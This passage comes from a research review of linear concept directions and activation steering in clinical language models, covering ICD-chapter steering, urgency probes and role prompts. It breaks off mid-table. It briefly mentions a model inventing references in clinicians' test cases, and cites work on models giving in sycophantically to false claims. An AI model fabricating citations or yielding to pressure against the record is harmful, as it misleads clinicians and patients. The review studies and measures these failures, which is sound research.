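A simpler rule uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. This is like a difference of means without subtracting the other group's mean. The rule's poor results suggest that averaging the notes in an ICD chapter could miss structure that a map between levels would find. The comparison isn't exact, since a hospital note contains far more than the name of a disease.

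The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand in each model. A linear formula can therefore recover the hierarchy, but no single direction represents it. Results can also be inconsistent across levels. Llama's activation for "dolphin" matched the vector for cetaceans (whales and dolphins) at the lower level but the vector for fish at the upper one. A clinical version might place a patient's disease in the right category but the wrong chapter, so a researcher should score each level separately.

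A map trained on one domain could often sort items from another, but changing the model's answer usually required a map trained on the same domain. More generally, a concept can be readable in places where steering does not work. In medicine, a map from categories to chapters trained on heart disease might likewise sort lung diseases well but fail to change what the model writes about them.

### Patient safety in embedding models

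Urgency is an ordered concept, like disease stage. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) tested it with real patients' questions and clinicians' grades, aiming to flag risky questions before a hospital chatbot answers them. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Even closed embedding models return this vector to the user, so the researchers could compute directions for two closed models as well as two open-weight ones.

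The researchers worked with oncologists to define three scales, each from 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from a cough to a swollen face with trouble breathing. Psychological urgency runs from no distress to suicidal intent. Topic sensitivity measures how sensitive the subject itself is, so a question about booking a screening scores 0 and one about telling children about a diagnosis scores 2.

The researchers began with 79,658 Czech queries to a cancer centre's website. They used harmless queries and riskier versions on the same topic, rewritten by a language model, and averaged the differences between the vectors in each pair. The topic should cancel out in this difference of means. The researchers then compared the directions with the grades that two oncologists gave to 90 real queries. The table uses weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts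 an error of two grades four times as heavily as an error of one.

| Scale | Between the two oncologists | One direction | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

On both urgency scales, a single direction did about as well as the two open-weight language models, which had to read the grading rules and generate an answer. It also processed about 30 times as many queries in the same time. The researchers computed the directions from grades 0 and 2 only, so the results suggest that the middle grade lies between those two.

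The scores for the directions are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction and reported the best one for each scale, using the same 90 queries to choose it and to score it. The instruction greatly affected the scores. For psychological urgency, a general instruction raised the score of the open-weight Qwen model from 0.67 to 0.81 and lowered that of Microsoft's Harrier model from 0.62 to 0.09. The logs contained only two queries with suicidal intent, so the real queries barely test the most dangerous case.

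The topic-sensitivity direction failed because Řeháček and colleagues had no pairs of queries on the same topic, a problem that also applies to hospital notes. For 82 percent of the sensitive queries, they subtracted the average of all the grade-0 queries, which are mostly about administration. Topic explained 81 percent of the variation in the resulting direction's scores, compared with 12 percent for medical urgency and 22 percent for psychological urgency. They therefore attribute the failure to the pairs and don't conclude that sensitivity has no direction. Pairs such as "What does stage IV mean?" and "How long do people live with stage IV?" would keep the topic fixed and change only how hard the question is to face.

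## Do models use these directions when they answer?

Activation patching changed the gender of the patients that models invented, so the models depended on that information when they wrote. For disease categories, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used steering. They added a chapter's direction to the residual stream while a model answered a question about a hospital note, and measured whether the right answer became more likely. The right answer became more likely on average in all eleven models, but the gain was tiny in most Gemma models and could be zero in two of them.

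### A multiple-choice question with a push at the last token

The researchers gave the model a whole discharge summary and a list of 17 ICD chapters, lettered A to Q, and asked for only the letter of the chapter that the principal diagnosis belonged to. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct letter, although some of the letters counted as correct are doubtful because the chapter list has mismatched names and codes. Guessing would give a probability of 1/17, or 0.059.

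They then ran the model again and changed the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the letter:

h′ = h + α · v̂

Here v̂ is the direction for the note's true chapter, scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the push. For example, they added the circulatory direction for a note about a heart attack. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, positive and negative, at every layer. They kept the layer and strength that worked best on one half of the notes and measured the effect of that setting on the other half.

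The researchers chose the direction from the note's label, so they in effect gave the model the answer. A gain shows that moving the activation towards "circulatory" moves the output towards the letter for circulatory disease, not that the model became better at reading notes. This is still informative because the directions come from the notes alone and contain nothing about letters, so the model itself has to link the disease to the option.

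In the results table, the last two columns give the average effect of random vectors of the same length, where the paper reports it, and the chapter effect minus that average, which the researchers call "chapter-specific."

| Model | Layer | Strength | Probability before | Change | 95% interval | Random push | Chapter-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 30 | 0.376 | +0.0685 | 0.0652 to 0.0719 | – | +0.044 |
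| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 | 10 | 0.465 | +0.0515 | 0.0475 to 0.0555 | – | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 3 | 0.422 | +0.0692 | 0.0645 to 0.0739 | −0.025 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.581 | +0.0406 | 0.0364 to 0.0447 | −0.017 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.111 | +0.0780 | 0.0695 to 0.0867 | – | +0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 8 | 100 | 0.099 | +0.0058 | 0.0053 to 0.0062 | −0.035 | +0.041 |
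| Gemma 3 4B, instruction | 8 | 100 | 0.443 | +0.0154 | 0.0115 to 0.0194 | +0.005 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma 4B | 6 | 100 | 0.483 | +0.0057 | 0.0030 to 0.0084 | +0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 5 | 100 | 0.321 | +0.0015 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | −0.032 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction | 2 | 100 | 0.553 | +0.0014 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma 27B | 11 | 100 | 0.496 | +0.0193 | 0.0154 to 0.0231 | −0.006 | +0.025 |

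The probability of the correct letter rose by 0.041 to 0.078 in the five Qwen-family models, which is 7 to 18 percent of its starting value in the four that could already do the task. It rose by at most 0.019 in the Gemma models, and the intervals for the two general 27-billion-parameter models include zero. The researchers' claim that all eleven models causally use the concept centres is therefore too strong for those two.

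A higher probability also doesn't always change the answer. If the correct letter's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.37 while a wrong one stays at 0.50, the model still gives the wrong answer. For this experiment, the study reports only the change in probability, not how many answers became correct.

### Were the pushes on Gemma too weak?

A push of 100 is a relatively larger intervention in some models than in others, because activations differ greatly in length. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the typical distance between the average activation of one chapter's notes and that of the other chapters' notes, at the layers they later used for steering free text. This distance was 18.1 in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in the instruction-following Gemma 3 4B, so a push of 100 is about five and a half times the distance in the Qwen model and 15 percent of it in the Gemma model.

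All six Gemma models and II-Medical-8B did best at a strength of 100, the largest in the sweep, so a larger strength might have worked better. The researchers state that the effect rises and then falls with strength in every model, but in these seven the sweep ended before any fall at the chosen layer could appear.

Activations also grow longer from layer to layer. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why identical strengths have different effects at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. It may explain why the best layers in the Gemma models were all between 2 and 11, in the first quarter of the network. A push of fixed length is relatively largest there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by multiplying the push by the length of the activation that it changes:

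h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v̂

With this formula, a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as the activation, whatever the layer or model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a relative scale for their free-text experiments but not for the multiple-choice question.

Weak pushes can't fully explain the small effect. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, random pushes of size 100 lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.099 to about 0.064, close to guessing. Pushes of that size were large enough to disrupt the model, yet the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.006.

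### Four controls, with figures for two

A push could raise the correct letter without acting on the concept, and the researchers planned four controls for this:

- For the shuffled-label control, they assigned notes to chapters at random and repeated the whole search for directions. If the resulting directions helped too, the procedure would be producing useful pushes from meaningless groups.
- For the wrong-chapter control, they added the direction of a different chapter, such as the respiratory direction for a circulatory note. If this helped as much, any push towards clinical content would do.
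- For the random-direction control, they added random vectors of the same length, with three or four random seeds per model.
- For the answer-letter control, they added the stored vector that the model multiplies with its final activation to score the correct letter. If this reproduced the effect, the chapter direction might be a disguised way of raising the letter directly.

The paper gives figures for the random directions in every model. In Qwen3-8B, it reports that the chapter directions are almost exactly at right angles to the answer-letter vectors (a cosine of 0.003 at layer 23). It also reports that adding the letter vectors did not reproduce the effect, but it does not say how large an effect they had. It gives no multiple-choice results for the shuffled-label or wrong-chapter controls. The missing wrong-chapter results matter most, because only that control can distinguish a direction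 for the right disease from one for medical content in general.

Random directions are a weaker comparison than the name "chapter-specific" implies. The chapter-specific effect is the actual gain minus the change from random pushes, so it is larger than the actual gain in the five of eleven models that random pushes made worse. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, it is 0.069 − (−0.025) = 0.094. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B it is 0.006 − (−0.035) = 0.041, so about six-sevenths of it is the harm done by random pushes. In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the chapter-specific effect is 0.033 even though the actual gain could be zero.

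Such a result shows that a push along the chapter direction disrupts the model less than a push along a random one. But we should expect this of many directions, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a push along a high-variance direction leaves the activation closer to those the model normally processes. A direction for the wrong chapter, or for the length of a note, might disrupt the model just as little.

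*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a particular word task, and compared each with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three non-random comparison vectors had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175, so a random control alone would have made the effect look specific to the right vector.

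The same paper changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. A similar test would suit the 17-way question, where every prompt listed the options in the same order. If the researchers shuffled the options, the circulatory direction should raise whichever letter stands for circulatory disease. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) ran all 23 alternative orders of four triage options for each of 60 cases. Seventeen options have too many orders to test them all, so researchers would have to use a random sample.

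### The most readable layers are not the most responsive

The chapters were almost equally readable at every layer, but the effect of a push varied greatly between layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the correct letter changed by only 0.022 between the weakest and strongest pushes at the layers where the chapters were most readable, but by 0.283 at some earlier layers where they were almost as readable. The researchers describe this as a fifteen-fold difference, though 0.283 is about thirteen times 0.022. In all five Qwen-family models, steering worked best between roughly 60 and 85 percent of the way through the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the model turns its computation into words at these layers, and that the same intervention does little elsewhere.

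The best setting in the sweep raised the probability by about 0.07, so pushes at the sensitive layers must also have lowered it by about 0.21, which is most of the 0.283 swing. A layer can produce a large swing because the model needs the chapter direction there, or because any strong push there disrupts the model. The study doesn't report the swing for random vectors, which would distinguish these two explanations.

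The fixed strengths also exaggerate the role of depth. In Qwen3-8B, the projections on the chapter directions grow 130-fold from the first layer to the last, so a push of 30 is a much larger relative change in the early layers. The researchers also measured readability on the average over the note's tokens but added the direction at the last token of the prompt, after the list of options. The chapter might therefore be readable in the note at a layer where attention has not yet carried it to the last token.

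It isn't clear which layers were most readable. The researchers state that the best steering layer differs from the most readable one in all five Qwen-family models. But in the appendix on readability, the "peak" layer is 23 for Qwen3-8B and 24 for II-Medical-8B, and these are also their best steering layers.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a gap between reading and steering, though it studied emotions rather than clinical concepts. It tested three models that process text, sound and images, and scaled each push to the length of the activation. The best layers for steering lay between 48 and 74 percent of the depth in all three, while the best layers for reading ranged from 29 to 100 percent. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a push towards joy at the most readable layer raised the joy score of the model's text by 0.02, the same as a random push.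 A push at four middle layers together raised it by 0.55, so the reported 26-fold gap compares one layer with four. A push at a single middle layer raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as at the most readable layer, but the interval for that result just includes zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues present their finding as a clinical confirmation of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, such as the city where a landmark stands. For each fact, they used a form of activation patching to find the layers whose activations could restore the right answer after they had scrambled the subject's name. They then edited the model's weights at one layer at a time to make it give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching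 results raised this to 94.8 percent. Knowing which layers restored a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues compared two interventions, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare an intervention with a classifier. The practical lesson of both studies is that researchers have to search directly for a good steering layer.

If steering along a direction changes nothing, that also doesn't prove the model ignores it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer had no effect on the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the steering worked at first but its effect faded within a few layers, as if later layers had corrected it. Steering at a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. The low swing at some layers of Qwen3-8B could have a similar cause.

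### The SAE direction against the plain difference of means

Vaidyanathan and colleagues had two candidate directions for each chapter, one from SAE features and one from subtracting average activations. They pushed activations along each direction in three models, using the same notes, layers and strengths. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct letter.

| Model | Direction | Strength 3 | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 100 |
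|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | +0.002 | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAE | +0.006 | +0.017 | +0.038 | +0.003 |
| II-Medical-8B | Plain | +0.001 | – | +0.025 | +0.049 |
| II-Medical-8B | SAE | +0.001 | – | +0.030 | +0.073 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Plain | – | −0.029 | −0.153 | −0.357 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SAE | – | +0.009 | −0.053 | −0.353 |

The SAE direction did better than the plain direction in nearly every comparison and never did worse. The gap is clearest in Qwen3-8B, where the plain direction had almost no effect at low strengths and did serious damage at 100. The researchers attribute this to components of the plain direction that occur together with a chapter but play no part in the model's answer. In their account, these components make part of every push wasted or harmful, while the SAE direction concentrates on features that later layers use.

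The comparison could favour either direction because the researchers tested each model at only one layer (25 in Qwen3-8B, 17 in II-Medical-8B and 45 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). None of these was the model's best layer in the main experiment. Layer 45 was a poor choice for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the SAE direction gained at most 0.009 there, compared with 0.069 at layer 32. A fair test would search for the best layer and strength separately for each direction, then score both on held-out notes.

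Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for non-medical concepts in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They used labelled texts to find the SAE features that best separated the two groups, multiplied the scores of those features, rebuilt the activations and then took the difference of means. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made steering work on more of the 50 prompts for all six concepts. The gain was 2 percentage points for one concept and up to 16 for political speech. Each prompt counts for 2 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. The SAE version also had two extra settings to tune.

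These results seem to contradict AxBench, in which the difference of means beat SAEs, but AxBench used single features that already had descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen, who disputed AxBench, tuned the strength for each feature. They also used labels to choose or weight features, as did Vaidyanathan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. SAEs may therefore steer well mainly when researchers already have labels for the concept, in which case the SAE cleans up a direction they could have computed without it.

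### The medical model that always gave the same answer

II-Medical-8B did worse on the question than any other Qwen-family model. It gave the same letter for about 98 percent of notes in the study and was right 6.2 percent of the time, close to the 5.9 percent expected from guessing. The model's extra medical training used reasoning data, according to Intelligent Internet's online description, *II-Medical-8B*.

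Its activations did distinguish the notes. At the last token before the answer, the average projection was 74 on the direction for the true chapter and −4.9 on the directions for other chapters, the clearest separation of any model in the study. Pushing the activations along the true chapter's direction raised the average probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. Random pushes raised it by 0.016, so the true chapter's direction added 0.057 beyond the random effect. The paper calls this "roughly thirty-five times" the random effect, but it is about 3.6 times.

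The researchers conclude that the model's clinical concepts are intact and that the fault lies in the step from concept to answer. The large separation supports this, and stopping the model from always choosing one letter could not alone explain the gain, since spreading the probability evenly over the options would give only 0.059. But the damage may be specific to the test, which required the model to name a letter immediately, without reasoning. A model trained to reason at length may do this badly. Asking it to write out its reasoning first would show whether it still gives the same answer to every question.

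The push is also less useful for correcting answers than it sounds, because it requires knowing the correct chapter in advance. Someone who didn't know the chapter would have to choose the direction with the largest projection, and could then report that chapter without asking the model for a letter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not say how often that chapter would be correct. Even with the correct direction, the right letter had an average probability of about one in seven.

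Fraile Navarro and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about where triage answers go wrong, using Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen3-8B, the model II-Medical-8B is based on. They gave each model the same cases twice, once asking for a free answer and once offering four lettered options. SAE features that responded to medical content were active on the case in both versions but inactive at the token just before the letter. A classifier could tell emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 from the case itself, but did worse at the token before the letter.

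The two studies agree that models process the case and that much can go wrong when they answer. They disagree about the last token, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the chapter strongly represented. Both results could be correct, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues followed three general medical features per layer, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues followed a combination of many features tied to one chapter. But if the medical features are normally inactive at that token, adding a chapter direction there creates a state that rarely occurs when the model answers on its own.

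### What adding a direction can prove

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that researchers often merge: that a feature tracks a concept, that steering with it can change behaviour, that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. Steering usually tests only the second claim, because researchers can choose a strength far beyond the feature's natural range.

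Their main example is an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on names the model doesn't recognise. Steering strongly with it raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent. But when Che and Li set the feature at the name itself to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and the interval included zero. Other tests at natural values did show effects, including one on a direction for refusing instructions, so the method can detect them.

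To test whether a direction is enough to produce an answer and how much the model depends on it, researchers take pairs of inputs and copy the projection on that direction from one to the other. Suppose a model gives the answer letter for circulatory disease a probability of 0.60 for a heart-failure note and 0.05 for a similar pneumonia note, a difference of 0.55. Setting the pneumonia note's projection on the circulatory direction to the heart-failure value might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.16, which is 0.11/0.55, or 20 percent of the difference. Setting the heart-failure note's projection to the pneumonia value might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.27, or 60 percent of the difference. The direction would then be far from enough to produce the answer, but the model would depend on it considerably.

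The two percentages can differ widely. Che and Li computed a difference-of-means direction between known and unknown names in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying an unknown name's value along this direction into a known name transferred 89 percent of the difference in behaviour, but the reverse removed only 7 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. A test that only added the direction would have made it look important in Llama and missed most of its effect in Gemma.

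By these standards, the concept-centre study provides good evidence that pushes along the chapter directions change the answers of Qwen models. It did not set activations along those directions to natural values. The best push for Qwen3-8B had a size of 30, about 1.7 times the typical distance between chapters, and was added to whatever the note had already contributed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that negative pushes lowered the probability of the correct letter. That would happen if the model used the direction, but also if the push did general damage, and random pushes lowered the probability in five of the eight models with reported figures.

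### What a removal test would add

The study reports no removal test. In the simplest version, a researcher would set a circulatory note's projection on the circulatory direction to m, the average for notes from other chapters, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

h′ = h − (h · v̂ − m) v̂

If removing the direction lowered the probability of the circulatory letter much more than removing random directions did, that would show that the model's answer depends on the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran this kind of test on a behaviour it calls derailing. Removing the direction reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random one reduced it to 19. When the items used for finding and testing the direction were swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5 after removing the direction and stayed at 23 after removing a random one.

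A small drop would be harder to interpret, because a model can represent the same thing more than once. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 for circulatory notes and both 0 for other notes. Deleting the first entry leaves the second, which still separates the notes perfectly, and later layers may use either one. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the changed activations was as accurate as the old one in almost every case. When the information is still there after the deletion, the size of the drop in the model's performance doesn't show whether the model needed it.

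Jiang used a form of concept erasure, removing directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. Some of the representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction.

For the ICD chapters, the researchers would also need to choose which tokens to change. Attention can bring in the diagnosis from any part of the note, so removing the circulatory direction only at the last token might leave the answer unchanged even if the model relied on that direction elsewhere. They could remove it from every token of the note and the last token, retrain the probe to check that the chapter is no longer readable, and repeat the removal with the same number of random directions. They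 could use the other 16 letters to check whether the effect is selective, because removing what identifies circulatory disease should make the model less likely to choose the circulatory letter for cardiac notes but leave its answers for pneumonia and kidney stones much as they were.

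## Do the directions track what a model writes in free-text clinical answers?

Most clinical tools write paragraphs, such as a draft assessment or a reply to a patient, rather than choosing one letter from a list of 17. The model produces this text one token at a time, so a chapter direction is useful only if it keeps responding to the right disease throughout the answer. To control the text, researchers also need to be able to change what the model writes by pushing its activations along the direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both conditions, and asked two clinicians whether answers that scored higher on the correct chapter's direction were better.

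### A score for every token

The researchers give each generated token a score that they call target-chapter dominance:

dominance = p_true − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₇) / 17

Here p₁ to p₁₇ are the token's projections on the 17 chapter directions, and p_true is the projection on the direction for the note's true chapter. If the true chapter's projection is 12 and the other sixteen average 3.5, the mean of all 17 is 4 and the score is 8. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of anything that raises all the projections equally, such as general medical vocabulary.

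They tracked the score in 170 generations per model, using ten held-out notes from each chapter. Base models continued the discharge summary, while chat models wrote an assessment with a diagnosis, alternatives and a treatment plan. Generations were capped at 2,000 tokens. The median length was more than 1,200 tokens for most models, but only 359 for II-Medical-8B.

The average score was positive at every position in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect size stayed near 0.5 from the 100th token to the 2,000th. The effects were smaller in the Gemma models, and in II-Medical-8B the effect was near zero at first and rose later. If the effect size is the average score divided by its standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve, then at an effect size of 0.5 about 31 percent of generations score below the average of the 17 chapters at a given token. A monitor that used a single token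 would therefore often be wrong.

Single tokens are also a weak point because the directions come from averages over whole notes, and a direction can work less well on tokens unlike those it came from. Sadeghi and Becker explain the weak results of maximum pooling this way. They had computed their directions at the last token, and the other tokens can have different averages and a different spread.

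The score's persistence is expected, because the note, including its discharge diagnosis, stays in the model's context and the model is writing about the same disease. A score that responded only to cardiac vocabulary would also stay high through 2,000 tokens about heart failure. The researchers could test this by giving the finished text, without the note, to a different model and computing the score again. If it stayed just as high, the text alone would be enough to produce it.

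Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind for a different signal in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Some of these probes were paired with small adjustments to the model's weights, and the researchers tested those probes on text from other models. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text, so most of that signal did not depend on which model had written the text.

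### Assigning the model a specialty

Developers often begin a prompt by giving the model a role, such as "You are a cardiologist." Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether a prompt could move the chapter directions by repeating the 17-way question under six conditions: the specialty that matched the note's true chapter, a deliberately wrong specialty, a random specialty, a general physician, a non-clinical role and no role.

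The table compares the matching role with the wrong role by projection on the true chapter, and the matching role with no role by accuracy. The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Projection, matching against wrong role (t) | Accuracy gain over no role (points) | p for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.18 | 5.9 | 0.0002 |
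| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.92 | 4.1 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.63 | 3.8 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.53 | 2.9 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3.70 | 7.6 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction | 2.90 | 8.2 | < 0.0001 |
| MedGemma 4B | 5.59 | 7.4 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 3.12 | 11.2 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction | 5.92 | 4.7 | 0.0001 |
| MedGemma 27B | 6.80 | 5.9 | < 0.0001 |

Every gain is a multiple of 1/340, so the test probably used 340 notes, 20 per chapter. If so, the gains amount to 10 to 38 more correct answers. A wrong specialty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the Qwen models and about two points in the instruction-following Gemma models.

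The researchers chose the matching role from the note's label, so a model could guess part of the answer from the role alone. For example, a model told that it is a cardiologist can guess that the patient has heart disease. If the models had only followed the role, they would have been right almost every time with the matching role and wrong almost every time with the wrong one. Instead, accuracy rose only slightly with the matching role and barely fell with the wrong one, which shows that the models answered mainly from the note. This is reassuring for a hospital that uses one fixed role for all its patients.

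The projections are less informative. In Qwen3-8B, a random specialty left the projection on the true chapter almost unchanged (a shift of −0.08, p = 0.83), while the matching specialty raised it by 1.30 more than the random one. A random specialty has no connection to the true chapter, so there was little reason to expect a shift. The reported comparisons cover only the true chapter, so they don't show whether calling the model a haematologist raises the projection on blood diseases for a patient with a bad knee, which is the question that matters for safety.

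Where researchers read the activation also matters. Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the last tokens before the answer are formatting. On identical prompts to Qwen3.5-27B, the role shifted the activation at the last token 3.5 times as much without the template as with it. The researchers conclude that the template hides an effect still present elsewhere in the prompt. The template could instead weaken the effect itself, and reading the earlier tokens with and without it would distinguish the two explanations.

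Roles have larger effects on decisions that depend on judgement. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models a one-sentence role and asked them to choose between home, routine care and emergency care for each patient. The emergency physician and emergency nurse roles raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. Medical roles also made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 points in one model. This would explain both results, since choosing emergency care more often raises accuracy when most patients are emergencies and lowers it when few are.

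### Steering while the model writes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the directions affect free text by adding the direction for each note's true chapter to the residual stream at every generated token. Three models each wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 held-out notes, and the researchers counted how many diagnoses fell in the correct chapter. In the earlier multiple-choice task, adding the direction at a single token had raised the probability of the correct letter.

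| Model | Extra correct diagnoses per 100 | p | Changed answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.11 | 0.047 | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.34 | 0.001 | 136 | 87 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction | 1.23 | 0.080 | 118 | 69 | 49 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. For Qwen3-8B, a net gain of 1.11 percent of 1,624 notes is 18 notes, so the 74 changes must be 46 corrections and 28 new errors. A sign test on these splits reproduces the paper's p-values. Steering introduced between 56 and 71 errors for every 100 diagnoses it corrected.

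The combined p-value for the three models is 0.00046, so the effect is probably real, though small. Random directions did not help, and the direction for a wrong chapter lowered accuracy. The paper gives a range of doses for the two Qwen models but only one result per model. If the researchers picked the best dose using the same notes, the p-values are too low.

The paper presents the experiment as a simulation of a hospital that knows which department a system serves, but the direction for each patient came from their diagnosis, not from a department. A cardiology ward also treats patients whose main problem is pneumonia, and a fixed push along the circulatory direction would steer the model toward the wrong chapter for them. The net benefit would depend on how many patients have the diagnosis that their ward suggests.

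#### Scaling the dose

A push of fixed length is relatively much weaker in some models than in others, so the researchers set the dose here as a fraction of the typical distance between one chapter's average activation and that of the others. A dose of 0.55 is a push of about 10 in Qwen3-8B and about 367 in the instruction-following Gemma 3 4B. The push length that worked in Qwen3-8B was 2 percent of this distance in the Gemma model, where it changed 13 of the 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction.

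A push could also be scaled to the length of the activation itself, but that length varies widely between models. At the layers steered in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), it averaged about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Activations can also be much longer than any difference between the groups of texts. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that reads text and images, activations had average lengths of 244 to 391. The differences between emotional and neutral inputs were only 33 to 59 long, so a push as long as the activation would have been about seven times too large.

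Steering with unscaled doses can produce false findings. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer with a fixed raw dose, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, but correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend.

The number of changed answers matters because an average gain of zero is evidence against the direction only if the push was strong enough to change a fair number of answers. The push changed 13 of 1,624 answers, so it was too weak to test the direction. If it had changed 118, 59 for the better and 59 for the worse, it would have been strong enough to alter diagnoses but no better than chance at improving them.

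#### Steering against a prompt

Steering also worked well in a study that counted both kinds of change. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, steered two models to stand by a correct answer when a user pressed them with a false claim about a patient's record. They tuned the strength separately for each model and steered only when a detector found a false claim or pressure. Across 600 conversations per model, steering made MedGemma 1.5 4B hold out longer in 551 and give in sooner in 12. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 487 and 48. The task was easier in one respect than the chapter experiment, where the model had to reach the diagnosis itself. Here the correct answer was in the record, and the models usually gave it before the pressure began.

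A hospital that knows the relevant specialty could also write it in the prompt, but the chapter experiment does not compare steering with that. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, made the comparison for occupations such as corporate lawyer and law professor. They subtracted a model's activations under its default prompt from those under a role prompt, then added the difference to the model's activations without the role prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this at best matched the role prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did about 20 points worse than the role prompt, although the directions were as stable and as easy to tell apart as Qwen's. Over 30 turns of conversation, the role did not last longer with steering than with prompting.

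### Do clinicians prefer answers with higher scores?

For the clinician study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 41 musculoskeletal cases from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. Qwen3.5-27B answered each case with no role, with the matching specialty and with a wrong specialty. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the three answers in pairs, without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie. After the raters reported invented references in three cases, the researchers dropped those cases because the model had no web access to look references up. The remaining 38 cases gave 228 judgements, including 34 ties.

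Before seeing any ratings, the researchers averaged the dominance score over each answer and predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher average. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Clinicians' choices | Agreement with the score | Agreement, half with larger gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
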